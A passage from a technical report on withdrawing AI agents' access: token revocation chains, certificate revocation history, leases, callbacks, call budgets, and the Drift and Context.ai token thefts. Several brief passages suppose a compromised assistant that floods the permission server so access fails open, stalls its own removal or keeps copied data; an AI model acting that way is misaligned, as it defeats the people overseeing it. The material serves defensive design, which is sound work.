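Revoking a chain is also laborious, because OAuth's standard revocation request cancels one token. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no standard request for cancelling every token that belongs to one user, program or task. A security team dealing with an attack might have to send thousands of requests.

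The company can work around this within its own systems by having every agent use token exchange and keeping a derivation tree of the tokens. At 09:00 the authorisation server cancels every token descended from the assistant's, but not any token the second agent obtained through C. Services that don't check tokens with the server may still accept the cancelled ones until they expire.

### Tokens that agents narrow without the issuer

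Some tokens let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Macaroons, a design from 2014, do this with a chain of signatures. The issuer signs the token's identifier with a secret key. To add a restriction such as "documents 1 to 30 only", the assistant signs the restriction using the current signature as the key, and the result replaces the old signature. The folder service has the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and check every restriction. The second agent can add more restrictions but cannot remove the assistant's, because it would need an earlier signature that the assistant did not pass on. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without the issuer's secret key.

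This is convenient when agents create other agents quickly or the issuer is offline, but the issuer may not know that the second agent has a token. Cascading revocation is still possible because each narrowed token contains the original identifier. If the company puts that identifier on a list of cancelled tokens, every version stops working at services that check the list.

Cutting off only the second agent is harder, because someone has to identify its version of the token. Biscuit helps by giving each added block its own revocation identifier. The company can't cancel the assistant's token and keep the second agent's (non-cascading revocation), because cancelling a token also cancels every token made from it. It would have to issue the second agent a new token first.

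### Proposals for revoking whole chains

In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an agenda for the authorisation and identity problems that widespread autonomous agents would raise. Many proposals to the IETF followed in 2026. The documents by Sweeney, Prasad and colleagues, McGuinness, and Chen and colleagues are individual Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that lapse after six months unless someone updates or replaces them. None is a standard, even where the draft gives "Standards Track" as its intended status.

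Sweeney proposes a delegation server that keeps the real credentials and uses them on the agents' behalf, much like the tool gateway in a caretaker design. An agent that wants to pass on a permission must ask the server, which checks that the new permission is narrower and records where it came from. After a revocation, the server must disable the named token within one second and every token derived from it within five. Tokens last an hour at most, but Sweeney's draft recommends a limit of 15 minutes. It also recommends chains of no more than five delegations.

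Those times are requirements in a specification, and the draft reports no measurements of a working system. Sweeney contrasts the design with tokens whose permissions agents can narrow offline. In Sweeney's design, the delegation server takes part in every step, so it can revoke permissions quickly, but agents cannot pass on or use permissions while it is down.

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), another individual draft, would let an administrator revoke an agent by name. The request includes a cascade depth, where 0 means only that agent and −1 means that agent and every agent below it. The request can also suspend an agent for a set time or remove only some of its permissions. The server replies with a list of the agents affected and the number of tokens cancelled.

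This would be convenient in an emergency, because the administrator would not have to find the tokens first. But the draft has no rule for an agent with two grantors. If B and C have both given D access, a server that revokes B and every agent below it could also cancel the permission D received from C. The draft's security considerations section contains only "TBD", and the draft's stated expiry date was 29 October 2026.

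Revocation is harder still when the agents belong to different organisations. Chen and colleagues describe a manufacturer's agent that places an order with a supplier. The supplier must check whether the agent's permission is still valid, but the manufacturer's servers may be unreachable when the order arrives. Chen and colleagues propose that the supplier decide locally, using revocation information, and refuse the order if that information is older than a fixed limit. Until an update arrives, the supplier may still accept a permission that the manufacturer has already withdrawn.

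## Why revoked web certificates kept working

Web browsers have had the supplier's problem for decades. Each time someone opens a secure website, the browser has to decide whether to trust a certificate, even though it may not be able to reach the organisation that issued it. Researchers found that for many years most browsers accepted certificates that their issuers had revoked.

### What a certificate is for

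When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs to check that the server belongs to the bank. The server has a secret private key and a matching public key, which anyone may see. It can prove that it has the private key without revealing it. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. It is signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that first checks that the applicant controls the domain. The CA usually has a certificate from another CA, and this chain of certificates ends at one of a small set of root certificates that come with the browser or operating system.

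A certificate is valid until its expiry date, but it may stop being safe long before then. A thief who steals a bank's private key can impersonate the bank, and one who steals the key of a certificate authority (CA) can issue certificates for any domain. Domains also change hands, and the previous owner may still have a valid certificate. In each case the CA can revoke the certificate, but it then has to inform every browser that might encounter the certificate.

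### Published lists and live queries

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a file in which a CA lists the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. Each certificate contains the address of its list, and the browser is meant to download the list before it completes the connection.

Revocation lists can be large. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 of them every day for six months. Half were under 900 bytes, but these small lists covered few certificates. The median certificate's list was 51 KB, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB. A browser can keep a copy, but 95% of the lists expired in less than 24 hours.

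The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser check a single certificate with the CA. The query and reply usually total less than 1 KB and take under 250 milliseconds. The page can't load until this check finishes, and a page that draws on dozens of domains may need dozens of queries. OCSP also reveals to the CA which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Most queries travel unencrypted, so anyone between the browser and the CA can see this too.

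With OCSP stapling, the website's server gets the signed reply from the CA in advance and sends it with the certificate. The browser doesn't have to contact the CA, which removes most of the delay and the privacy problem. But the original version covered only the website's own certificate, not those of the CAs above it, and each website's administrator had to turn it on. In a March 2015 scan, Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates had stapling support on every server that used them.

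Stapling also does little against a thief, who can set up a fake server that sends the stolen certificate without a stapled reply. An extension called Must-Staple addressed this by marking the certificate so that browsers would refuse it without a stapled reply. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, Must-Staple never gained wide browser support, and popular web servers implemented stapling in ways that could take a site offline. Scott Helme, who writes about web security, says site owners did not want their sites' availability to depend on a CA's server they didn't control.

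### When no answer comes

A browser that gets no reply from the CA can refuse the connection (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). The certificate standard defines the status only as "undetermined". Browser makers usually chose to fail open. If a browser failed closed, a fault at one CA would block thousands of working websites, and users would blame the browser, especially if the same pages loaded in another one.

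Failing open makes the check useless against the attackers it is meant to stop. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to divert the victim's traffic to a fake server, perhaps by controlling a café's wireless network. An attacker in that position can usually block the OCSP query too, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* credits this point to Adam Langley, then a Google engineer, who compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash (Entrust, 2023).

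Some browser developers concluded that live queries added no real security. Liu and colleagues thought browsers should fail closed instead, which would warn users of the risk and pressure CAs with unreliable servers. Browser makers objected that this would make the CAs' servers attractive targets, since attacking one could take down many websites. Liu and colleagues replied that other networks could store and distribute the CAs' signed answers. That would have made outages rarer, but the first browser to fail closed would still have seemed less reliable than its rivals.

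To see how browsers handled revoked certificates, Liu and colleagues created their own root certificate and built 244 tests. The tests varied the length of the certificate chain, which certificate in it was revoked, and how the browser could learn of the revocation. In some tests, the server that provided the revocation information was unreachable. The researchers ran the tests on 30 combinations of desktop browser and operating system, and also tested mobile browsers.

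No browser checked every certificate for revocation and refused the connection whenever it couldn't get an answer, though Internet Explorer came closest. On Apple computers, Chrome made no live checks for ordinary certificates. None of the mobile browsers checked at all. The Android browsers requested stapled replies but ignored them, even when the reply showed that the CA had revoked the certificate.

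These results are from 2015 and do not describe current browsers, but they show how the system could stay broken for so long. Administrators rarely revoked certificates and browsers rarely checked for revocations, so administrators and browser makers could each argue that the other's inaction made their own effort pointless.

### What administrators did after Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. It let anyone read up to 64 KB of a server's memory at a time, as often as they liked, without leaving a trace in the software's logs. The memory could include the server's private key, so administrators had to install the corrected software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

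Heartbleed was a natural experiment because so many websites had to do this at once. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues studied 628,692 certificates from the million most popular domains, using the CAs' revocation lists and roughly weekly scans of the internet. They used the optional features each server supported to identify those that had probably run the faulty software, including servers since repaired. In a test on servers already known to have had the bug, this method identified 98%.

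The researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys attackers could have stolen. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, administrators had replaced 27% of these certificates and revoked less than 13%. Administrators who replaced certificates because of Heartbleed did not revoke 60% of the old ones. A thief with the key to one of those old certificates could still impersonate the website, even though its owner had moved to a new certificate. Administrators reused the old key in 4% of the replacements, which made replacing those certificates pointless.

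Some administrators may have revoked their certificates after those three weeks, but probably few did, because the number of domains revoking certificates each day had already fallen most of the way back to normal. The CAs' publishing schedules were not the main cause of delay, since 95% of the lists were less than a day old. Revocations also dropped every weekend, which suggests that they depended on people being at work. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if nobody revoked the old certificates, a fifth of them would remain valid for at least two more years.

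Liu and colleagues followed a larger set of about five million certificates until March 2015. By then CAs had revoked more than 8% of the unexpired ones, mostly because of Heartbleed, compared with just over 1% before it. The researchers also found 4,384 certificates that contained no address for a CRL or an OCSP server, so a browser had nowhere to check whether they had been revoked. A later study by Halim, Danielsson and colleagues, *Temporal Analysis of X.509 Revocations and their Statuses*, tracked 36 million certificates for 120 days from issue and still described revocation as neither transparent nor well studied.

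### Sending the list in advance

Google tried to avoid live queries by sending Chrome a list of revoked certificates, called a CRLSet, in the background. Checking a list already on the computer adds almost no delay and reveals nothing to the CA. If the browser already has the list, an attacker on a café's network has no query to block.

But the list left out nearly all revoked certificates. Google limited it to 250 KB, dropped CRLs with too many entries and included only revocations with certain reason codes. Liu and colleagues found that just 0.35% of 11.5 million revoked certificates ever appeared in it. It included 41 of the 392 revoked certificates for the 1,000 most popular domains. Most of the certificates that did appear were added within a day, but Google often removed them long before they expired.

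Firefox adopted a similar list, OneCRL, for the certificates of CAs below the root. It had only eight entries in 2015. CA certificates deserve priority because a stolen CA key puts every domain at risk, but OneCRL did not help when an individual website, such as a bank's, had its own key stolen.

A newer system, CRLite, makes it practical to send every browser a complete list of revoked certificates. It uses filters, compact data structures that test whether a certificate is in a set without storing the whole set. A simple filter never misses a revoked certificate, but it wrongly flags some valid ones. Public logs record the certificates that CAs issue, so Mozilla can find these errors in advance and add a second filter to correct them.

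According to Mozilla's announcement post, *CRLite*, all desktop users have had the system since Firefox 137. Firefox updates the data every 12 hours and downloads an average of 300 kB a day, whereas downloading all the certificate revocation lists would take about 300 MB. Chrome's recent CRLSets are 600 kB and cover about 1% of revocations, while CRLite covers every revoked certificate in the public logs. Mozilla considers full coverage essential because about half of revocations give no reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

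CRLite also made Firefox faster. As its share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla then announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for certificates where the CA had checked only control of the domain.

A revocation still takes time to reach the browser. *Ballot SC063v4* (2023), a rule change by the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body for CAs and browser makers, gives a CA 24 hours to publish a new list after recording a revocation. Firefox then has to receive its next update.

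### Letting certificates expire

The same ballot made OCSP optional for CAs. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit CA, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its busiest that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who was visiting which website, but a court could have forced it to.

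The ballot also exempted short-lived certificates from revocation. It initially capped their lifetime at ten days, to match the longest time a CRL or OCSP reply could remain valid. A browser relying on a stored reply could already accept a revoked certificate for up to ten days, so a ten-day certificate that nobody could revoke was no worse. The limit fell to seven days in March 2026.

Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. Aas (2025) explains in *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025* that they contain no CRL or OCSP address because their short life is meant to reduce the need for revocation. They became generally available in January 2026 (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). They are optional, and the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026,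 according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

Ordinary certificates are getting shorter too. In April 2025, CAs and browser makers approved CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) without a vote against. The resulting limits appear in CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
|---|---|---|
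| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The main argument for relying on expiry is that the browser doesn't need to receive a message. It already has the expiry date and needs only a clock to check it, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking a query. Revocation requires the owner, the CA and the browser to act, and according to the ballot, it often doesn't happen on time even when everyone knows which certificates are affected.

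The limit on the age of the domain check matters as much as the certificate's lifetime. If a CA could renew a certificate using a year-old check, someone who had sold the domain could keep getting new certificates for it. Let's Encrypt plans to go further than the rules require by accepting a domain check for only seven hours from February 2028 (*Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*).

Short lifetimes leave less time to fix a failed renewal. Let's Encrypt suggests renewing a certificate about two thirds of the way through its life, which leaves 30 days for a 90-day certificate but only 53 hours for a 160-hour one. Administrators therefore have to automate renewal and monitor it. A thief can still do a great deal of damage in six days, so expiry limits the harm from a stolen key but doesn't prevent it.

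### Applying this to an AI assistant

A folder service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date has the same weakness as the mobile browsers of 2015. The company can identify such services in advance by presenting a cancelled token to each service that accepts tokens, much as Liu and colleagues tested browsers with revoked certificates.

A company replacing an AI assistant's leaked token could repeat a mistake made after Heartbleed. An engineer may issue a new token, see that the assistant works again and forget to cancel the old one. The company can avoid this by using a single command that issues the new token and cancels the old one.

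The company also has to decide what the folder service should do when it cannot reach the server that checks permissions. Allowing access by default, known as failing open, is risky even inside the company's own network. A compromised agent could flood the permission server with requests until it stopped responding, and the folder service would then let the agent back in. Denying access by default, known as failing closed, prevents this, but an outage would also lock out employees and other agents.

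The company can accept that drawback more easily than a browser maker can. It controls which services employees use, so it doesn't have to worry that they will switch to a competitor that fails open. It can also set a different rule for each resource, failing closed for the client folder and open for the staff handbook.

Sending revocation lists in advance should be easier for a company than for the web. A service needs to remember a cancelled token only until it expires. With 60-minute tokens, the list would usually be short enough to send in full to every service, without filters like CRLite's.

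The assistant's token already expires much sooner than a six-day certificate, but this helps only if the server checks whether the company still permits access to the folder each time the assistant uses its refresh token. A CA similarly has to recheck who controls a domain.

Expiry and revocation can only stop a certificate from being trusted in the future. Attackers could use Heartbleed to read a server's private key and users' data from the server's memory, and revoking the certificate did not recover the users' data. Cancelling the assistant's token likewise does not delete the copies the assistant has already made of the folder's contents.

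## How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

The exposure window is the time between the withdrawal of a permission and the moment it no longer works anywhere. For the assistant's token, the window opens at 09:00 on Monday, and its length depends on how the withdrawal reaches the folder service. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) treats a token as a cached copy of a permission. The token records what the company allowed when the authorisation server issued it, and it doesn't change if the company later withdraws the permission. Designers of processors and file systems have dealt with outdated copies for decades, and their methods also work for permissions.

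### Expiry, leases, callbacks and checks

The simplest method is expiry, which gives each copy a time to live (TTL), after which the holder must get a new one. The internet's domain name system works this way, but *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) points out that the data may change before the copy expires, and someone then has to detect any resulting error by other means.

Gray and Cheriton proposed leases. Under a lease, a server that gives a computer a copy of a file can't change the file for a fixed term, perhaps ten seconds, without that computer's approval. To make a change, the server requests approval from every computer holding a lease, and each one discards its copy as it approves. If a computer doesn't respond, the server waits for its lease to run out. No computer uses an outdated copy, because the change happens only after every old copy has been discarded or its lease has expired.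 Gray and Cheriton note that permission information needs a lease too, since computers use it when they open files.

Suppose the folder service has a ten-second lease on its copy of the folder's ACL. When the administrator removes the assistant at 09:00:00, the folder service normally approves the change within milliseconds. If it is unreachable, the permission server makes the change by 09:00:10 at the latest. Either way, the server can notify the administrator when the withdrawal is complete, which expiry and callbacks can't do by themselves. The folder service must hold the lease, because a compromised assistant that held it could delay its own removal by not answering. The server must also refuse new leases while a change is waiting, or renewals could postpone the change indefinitely.

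Using measurements from the V operating system, Gray and Cheriton estimated that a lease of just ten seconds on an unshared file would remove 90% of the traffic needed to keep copies up to date, compared with checking on every read. Total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. But leases depend on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the leaseholder's runs slow, the server may make the change while the leaseholder is still using its old copy.

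With callbacks, the server notifies every computer that has a copy when something changes. The Andrew file system did this, but if a message couldn't get through, the server made the change anyway, and the computer that missed the message could keep using old data. Andrew limited the problem by having each computer contact the server every ten minutes. Callbacks for permissions need a similar time limit, because a service has no way to detect a missed notice.

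The last method is to keep no copy and check on every use. An early version of the Andrew file system checked with the server each time a program opened a file, and the load became excessive as the system grew. The folder service would also need a rule for whether to allow or refuse access when the permission server doesn't respond, as browsers did when checking for revoked certificates.

### Old permissions and new documents

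An outdated permission can do more harm when someone adds documents after it is withdrawn. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder's access control list and then asks Charlie to put new documents in the folder. If the system checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new documents. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, calls this the "new enemy" problem. Zanzibar is the system that stores and checks permissions for Google services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube.

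The company could have the same problem at 09:10 if an employee adds a legal memo to the client folder, believing that the assistant no longer has access. The assistant can read the memo because its token still works. If it has already read the original 400 documents, the memo is the only document the withdrawal could still have protected.

Checking the newest ACL every time would solve this. But Google keeps copies of its ACLs in more than 30 locations around the world, and confirming that a copy is the newest requires slow communication between distant data centres. Zanzibar instead uses a consistency token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp:

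1. When someone saves new content, the application asks Zanzibar whether that person may do so. Zanzibar checks the latest ACLs and returns a zookie with a timestamp later than every permission change that came before.
2. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the content.
3. When someone tries to open that version, the application sends the zookie with its request. Zanzibar can use any copy of the ACLs that is at least as recent as the zookie.

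Alice removed Bob before Charlie added the documents, so any copy of the permissions recent enough for the documents also includes Bob's removal. This depends on a database that timestamps changes in the right order, even when they happen on different continents.

Most checks remain fast because most content isn't new. During one week in December 2018, checks with zookies more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer ones. Zanzibar could usually answer the checks with older zookies from a nearby copy, in a median time of about 3 milliseconds.

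A zookie stored with a document protects only the version it was stored with. If the document hasn't changed since Bob was removed, he might still be able to open it for a short time, because the zookie allows Zanzibar to use a copy of the ACL from before his removal. An application can prevent this by asking Zanzibar to use ACLs at least as recent as the removal. Neither the zookie nor this request helps if the folder service accepts signed tokens without checking an ACL.

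### Counting the calls

With expiry, the number of calls an agent can make after a withdrawal is at most:

```
calls per second × seconds left before the token expires
```

If the assistant makes two calls a second and received its 60-minute token just before 09:00, it can make up to 7,200 more calls. If it received the token at 08:40, the maximum is 4,800. If a notice reaches the folder service within five minutes, the maximum falls to 600.

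Even with that improvement, an assistant that reads one document per call can read all 400 documents in the folder in 200 seconds, before the notice arrives. To protect most of the folder from an assistant this fast, the company has to stop it within seconds. A ten-second delay would expose at most 20 documents.

Another option is to limit how many calls each credential allows. Parakhin proposes such a call budget, an idea that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* had also raised. If the budget is 50, the assistant has to return to the authorisation server after every 50 calls, and the server will not renew a permission that the company has withdrawn. After a withdrawal, the assistant can therefore make at most 50 more calls, or 20 if it had already used 30, however fast it works. A rate limit would slow the assistant down but never end its access.

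A budget of 50 adds one renewal for every 50 calls, which Parakhin counts as 2% overhead. With a budget of 10, the overhead is 10%.

Call budgets have several weaknesses:

- The folder service or a gateway has to do the counting, because a compromised agent could ignore its own counter. If several services accept the same token, they need a shared count.
- Each token has a separate budget. If the second agent has its own 50-call token, the two agents can make 100 calls between them.
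- A budget has no time limit. An agent that makes one call an hour could use a withdrawn permission for two days, so the token also needs an expiry time.
- Calls differ in how much damage they do. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most harmful 50, and one call that exports the whole folder would be enough.

### What a simulation adds

Parakhin compared the methods by simulating a sales agent that loses its permission at the start and makes 100 calls per tick, an arbitrary unit of time. Parakhin's "lease" is an ordinary expiry time, without the promise in Gray and Cheriton's design, and "check-on-use" means a check every 23 ticks.

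| Method | Assumption | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease (expiry) | The token lasts 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Check-on-use (periodic) | A check every 23 ticks, plus one tick of delay | 100 × 24 | 2,400 |
| Push (callback) | The notice takes five ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Call budget | 50 calls | None needed | 50 |

The simulated results matched the calculations exactly in all ten runs. Parakhin presents this as confirmation of the formulas, but a match was almost inevitable because the agent worked at a constant speed and every delay was fixed. If the tokens had lasted five ticks, expiry would have worked as well as push. A check before every call would have let almost no calls through after the withdrawal. The figure for periodic checks is based on a network delay of one tick, but the scenario lists five, which would have given 2,800.

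The ranking changed in Parakhin's other scenarios. In one, ten agents in a bank each made about one call every two ticks. Push allowed an average of 15 unauthorised operations, expiry 30, the call budget 32 and periodic checks 35. At that rate, an agent took about 120 ticks to use up its budget of 60 calls, which was also how long the tokens lasted, so the budget offered no advantage over expiry. In another, the system withdrew permissions automatically when agents behaved oddly. Periodic checks allowed about 11 unauthorised operations, compared with 108 for push, because the checks came every ten ticks.

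The simulation is therefore no evidence that one method is generally best. A company can learn more by measuring its agents' speed and its own delays and putting both into the formula.

### Cancelling and checking tokens in OAuth

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to cancel an OAuth token. To cancel a token it no longer needs, a program sends it to the authorisation server. The standard requires the server to be able to cancel refresh tokens and says it should be able to cancel access tokens. When the server cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if it can.

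Only the program that received a token can cancel it with this request. To cut off an assistant that doesn't cooperate, the company needs to use the authorisation server's administrative controls. The server reports success whether it cancelled a valid token or received an invalid one, so a script that sends the wrong token will appear to have worked.

Even a successful cancellation may have no immediate effect if the folder service accepts signed tokens without checking with the authorisation server. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest making such tokens short-lived or having the two servers communicate in some other way, for which they offered no standard. Other access tokens are reference numbers, and the service has to check with the authorisation server what each one permits, so a cancellation takes effect at the next check.

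*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) gives services a standard way to check whether a token is still active. A service can cache the answer to reduce traffic. If the folder service caches answers for five minutes, the assistant could make up to 600 calls after the company cancels its token, even though the service is following the standard. Richer says highly sensitive systems can turn caching off.

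### Notifying services about a withdrawal

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a set of standards for callbacks between organisations. Part of it, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), covers changes that should affect a session already under way, such as an administrator disabling an account. The issuer of a token can report these changes to the services that accept the token, and the services can report back, for instance that someone has moved to an unfamiliar network.

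Microsoft has used this approach on a large scale. Weinert (2020), in *Moving towards real time policy and security enforcement*, explains that the company first tried shortening its one-hour tokens, but found that this could make its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. The company then built continuous access evaluation, its own version of the OpenID design, while work on the standard continued.

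Services such as Exchange and SharePoint subscribe to events from Entra, Microsoft's identity system. Microsoft lists five such events: an administrator deletes or disables an account, someone changes its password, someone turns on multifactor authentication, an administrator revokes all its refresh tokens, or Entra judges the account to be at high risk. After such an event, the service rejects the account's tokens even if they haven't expired. It sends the client back to Entra, which decides whether to issue a new token.

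Because services no longer depend on expiry, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. Notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, long enough for 1,800 calls at two per second. If a notice never arrived, a new 28-hour token would allow 201,600 calls at the same rate.

Clients also have to be able to recognize the rejection and request a new token. Those that don't support the system get ordinary one-hour tokens instead. The system doesn't support guest accounts, which matters if an outside contractor's assistant uses one.

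How quickly access ends also depends on how the company withdraws it. Disabling an account triggers a notice, but Microsoft's list of events that trigger one does not include removing an account from a group. Microsoft warns that group changes can take up to a day to work. If the assistant can read the client folder because it belongs to a group, and the company removes it from that group at 09:00 on Monday, it may still have access until Tuesday morning. Microsoft recommends revoking the account's sessions when a change is urgent, but that interrupts everything the account is doing, including work unrelated to the folder.

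The German security company ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and published the results in September 2026 as *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*. Of the 740 services whose tokens the researchers could read, 33 supported continuous access evaluation, and only seven of those 33 services had tokens with the longer lifetime. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which companies use to store files and secrets, showed no sign of supporting continuous access evaluation.

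ERNW also measured how quickly four services responded. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected a token within 10 to 40 seconds of an event, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. All four blocked access from a forbidden network immediately, because a service can check the network address without waiting for a notice. ERNW measured each combination only three times, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that 15 minutes is closer to a worst case than a typical delay.

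More seriously, the client chooses with each request whether to ask for a token that supports the system. Microsoft's own programs regularly asked for ordinary tokens from services that support the system. A thief with a stolen refresh token could do the same, unless the company has tied that token to a device. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* notes that Microsoft extended the system to Power Platform in August 2026, but finds it much less widespread than many administrators probably assume.

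Entra's sign-in logs show which sessions used these tokens. According to ERNW, setting any sign-in frequency in the access policy brings the tokens' lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes. That is a sensible precaution for the client folder because it limits the damage if a notice fails.

### When someone steals the token

Two recent incidents involved AI products that had standing permission to use customers' data. In both, attackers stole tokens that were still valid.

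The first involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that Salesloft found attackers had been in its development platform between March and June 2025. They stole tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts with other services, including Salesforce and Google Workspace. Google researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the attackers used the tokens to enter Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August, and that more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

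On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens. Salesloft did not mention in the alert that the tokens had been stolen, so customers had little reason to check for stolen data (Krebs on Security, 2025). According to Wiz, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens, and Google revoked the affected Workspace tokens after finding that attackers had also opened a few mailboxes.

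Nobody had yet withdrawn the permissions during the ten days of theft in August, so those days were not an exposure window in the sense used above. Faster revocation would have helped only after someone noticed the theft. Shorter-lived access tokens might not have helped much, since the attackers also had refresh tokens.

Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) describes how the attackers searched the Salesforce data for other credentials and took passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. These stayed valid after Drift's tokens were revoked, until someone cancelled each one separately. If the client folder contains passwords, the company should change them when it withdraws the assistant's access, because the assistant may have copied them.

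The second incident began at Context.ai, which makes AI agents for office work. Trend Micro traces it to malware that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. The attackers obtained tokens for Google Workspace and used them to reach Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. In a statement quoted in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, Vercel said that the attackers took over the Google Workspace account of an employee who used Context.ai. From there they reached some of Vercel's systems and settings that Vercel had not marked as sensitive.

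Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), dated 19 April, says that the incident affected a consumer product the company had released in June 2025, not its enterprise customers' installations. That distinction offers limited protection to a company like Vercel, because one employee can connect a consumer product to a work account. Vercel published the Context.ai application's identifier so that other organisations could search their accounts for the application and withdraw its access.

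Lodderstedt and colleagues say in RFC 7009 that cancelling unused tokens makes abuse less likely, though they state that the RFC does not aim to prevent token theft. A company can apply this by regularly listing the AI products connected to its accounts and withdrawing the permissions nobody needs. A thief who then breaks into an AI company will find fewer working tokens.

### Choosing a method

For the client folder, it is best to check the token every time it is used. Two checks a second add negligible load, and the folder service can refuse access when it cannot complete a check. The company should still give the token a short lifetime, in case the assistant uses a service that skips the check. The search index has a separate delay of up to 24 hours, which faster token checks do not shorten.

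Most companies will need several methods, because some services accept only signed tokens and others can't receive notices. The call counts below assume an agent making two calls a second.

| Method | When access ends | Calls after withdrawal | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | When the token runs out | Up to 7,200 with a 60-minute token | Nobody can end access sooner | Low-risk data, and as a backup for the other methods |
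| Lease | When the service approves the change or its lease ends | Up to 20 with a ten-second lease | Needs accurate clocks | Internal services where the company must know that a withdrawal is complete |
| Callback | When the notice arrives | Up to 600 if it takes five minutes | A lost notice leaves access open until expiry | Large numbers of services that can all receive notices |
| Check with saved answers | When the saved answer expires | Up to 120 if the service saves answers for one minute | Can still accept a cancelled token | Busy services with moderately sensitive data |
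| Check on every use | At the next call | None, apart from a call already under way | Adds a delay and depends on the permission server | Sensitive data such as the client folder |
| Call budget | When the agent has used its remaining calls | Up to 50 with a 50-call budget | Needs a trusted counter and a separate expiry time | Fast agents, where checking every call would cost too much |

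## Stopping actions already approved or scheduled

At 08:30 on Monday, the assistant asked a scheduler to copy the client folder to an outside auditor's server at 11:00. The scheduler confirmed that the assistant could read the folder and accepted the job. The company withdrew the assistant's permission to read the folder at 09:00, but if the scheduler runs the job with its own credentials, cancelling the assistant's token will not stop the copy.

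Programmers call the interval between the 08:30 check and the 11:00 export a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If the checked fact changes during the gap, the program acts on the old answer. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied such gaps in AI agents using 66 tasks in which something the agent had checked, such as a file, could later change. Three defences together reduced the vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%. The export differs from these tasks because the permission changes while the folder stays the same.

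### Why earlier checks miss the withdrawal

A common safeguard is to compare version numbers. If the folder was at version 12 when the assistant planned the export, the export service goes ahead only if the folder is still at version 12. This catches an edited document but not a withdrawn approval, because withdrawing an approval doesn't change the version number.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) compared several checks using 300 requests to change a support ticket. One service held the approvals and another held the ticket. Checking only the ticket's version let through every change whose approval the owner had withdrawn. Rechecking the approval before the change caught withdrawals made before the recheck but missed every one made between the recheck and the change.

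Conventional software has had the same fault. Jenkins is a program that builds and tests other programs automatically, and its administrators can approve or reject build scripts. According to a security advisory (Jenkins, 2024), users could rerun an old build after an administrator had revoked approval of its script. The flaw did not affect scripts that nobody had ever approved. The fix was to check the approval again before each rebuild.

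### Five things to check at the moment of change

Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorization, puts the decisive check at the point where a change becomes lasting. The service making the change must find at least one complete and current justification for that exact change. A justification has five parts:

| Part | What must be true of the export at 11:00 | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
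| Grant | A permission that is still in force covers this export | The permission server |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold, for instance that the server belongs to the auditor | Whoever keeps each fact |
| Dependencies | Any required earlier step has finished, such as removing personal data | The scheduler |
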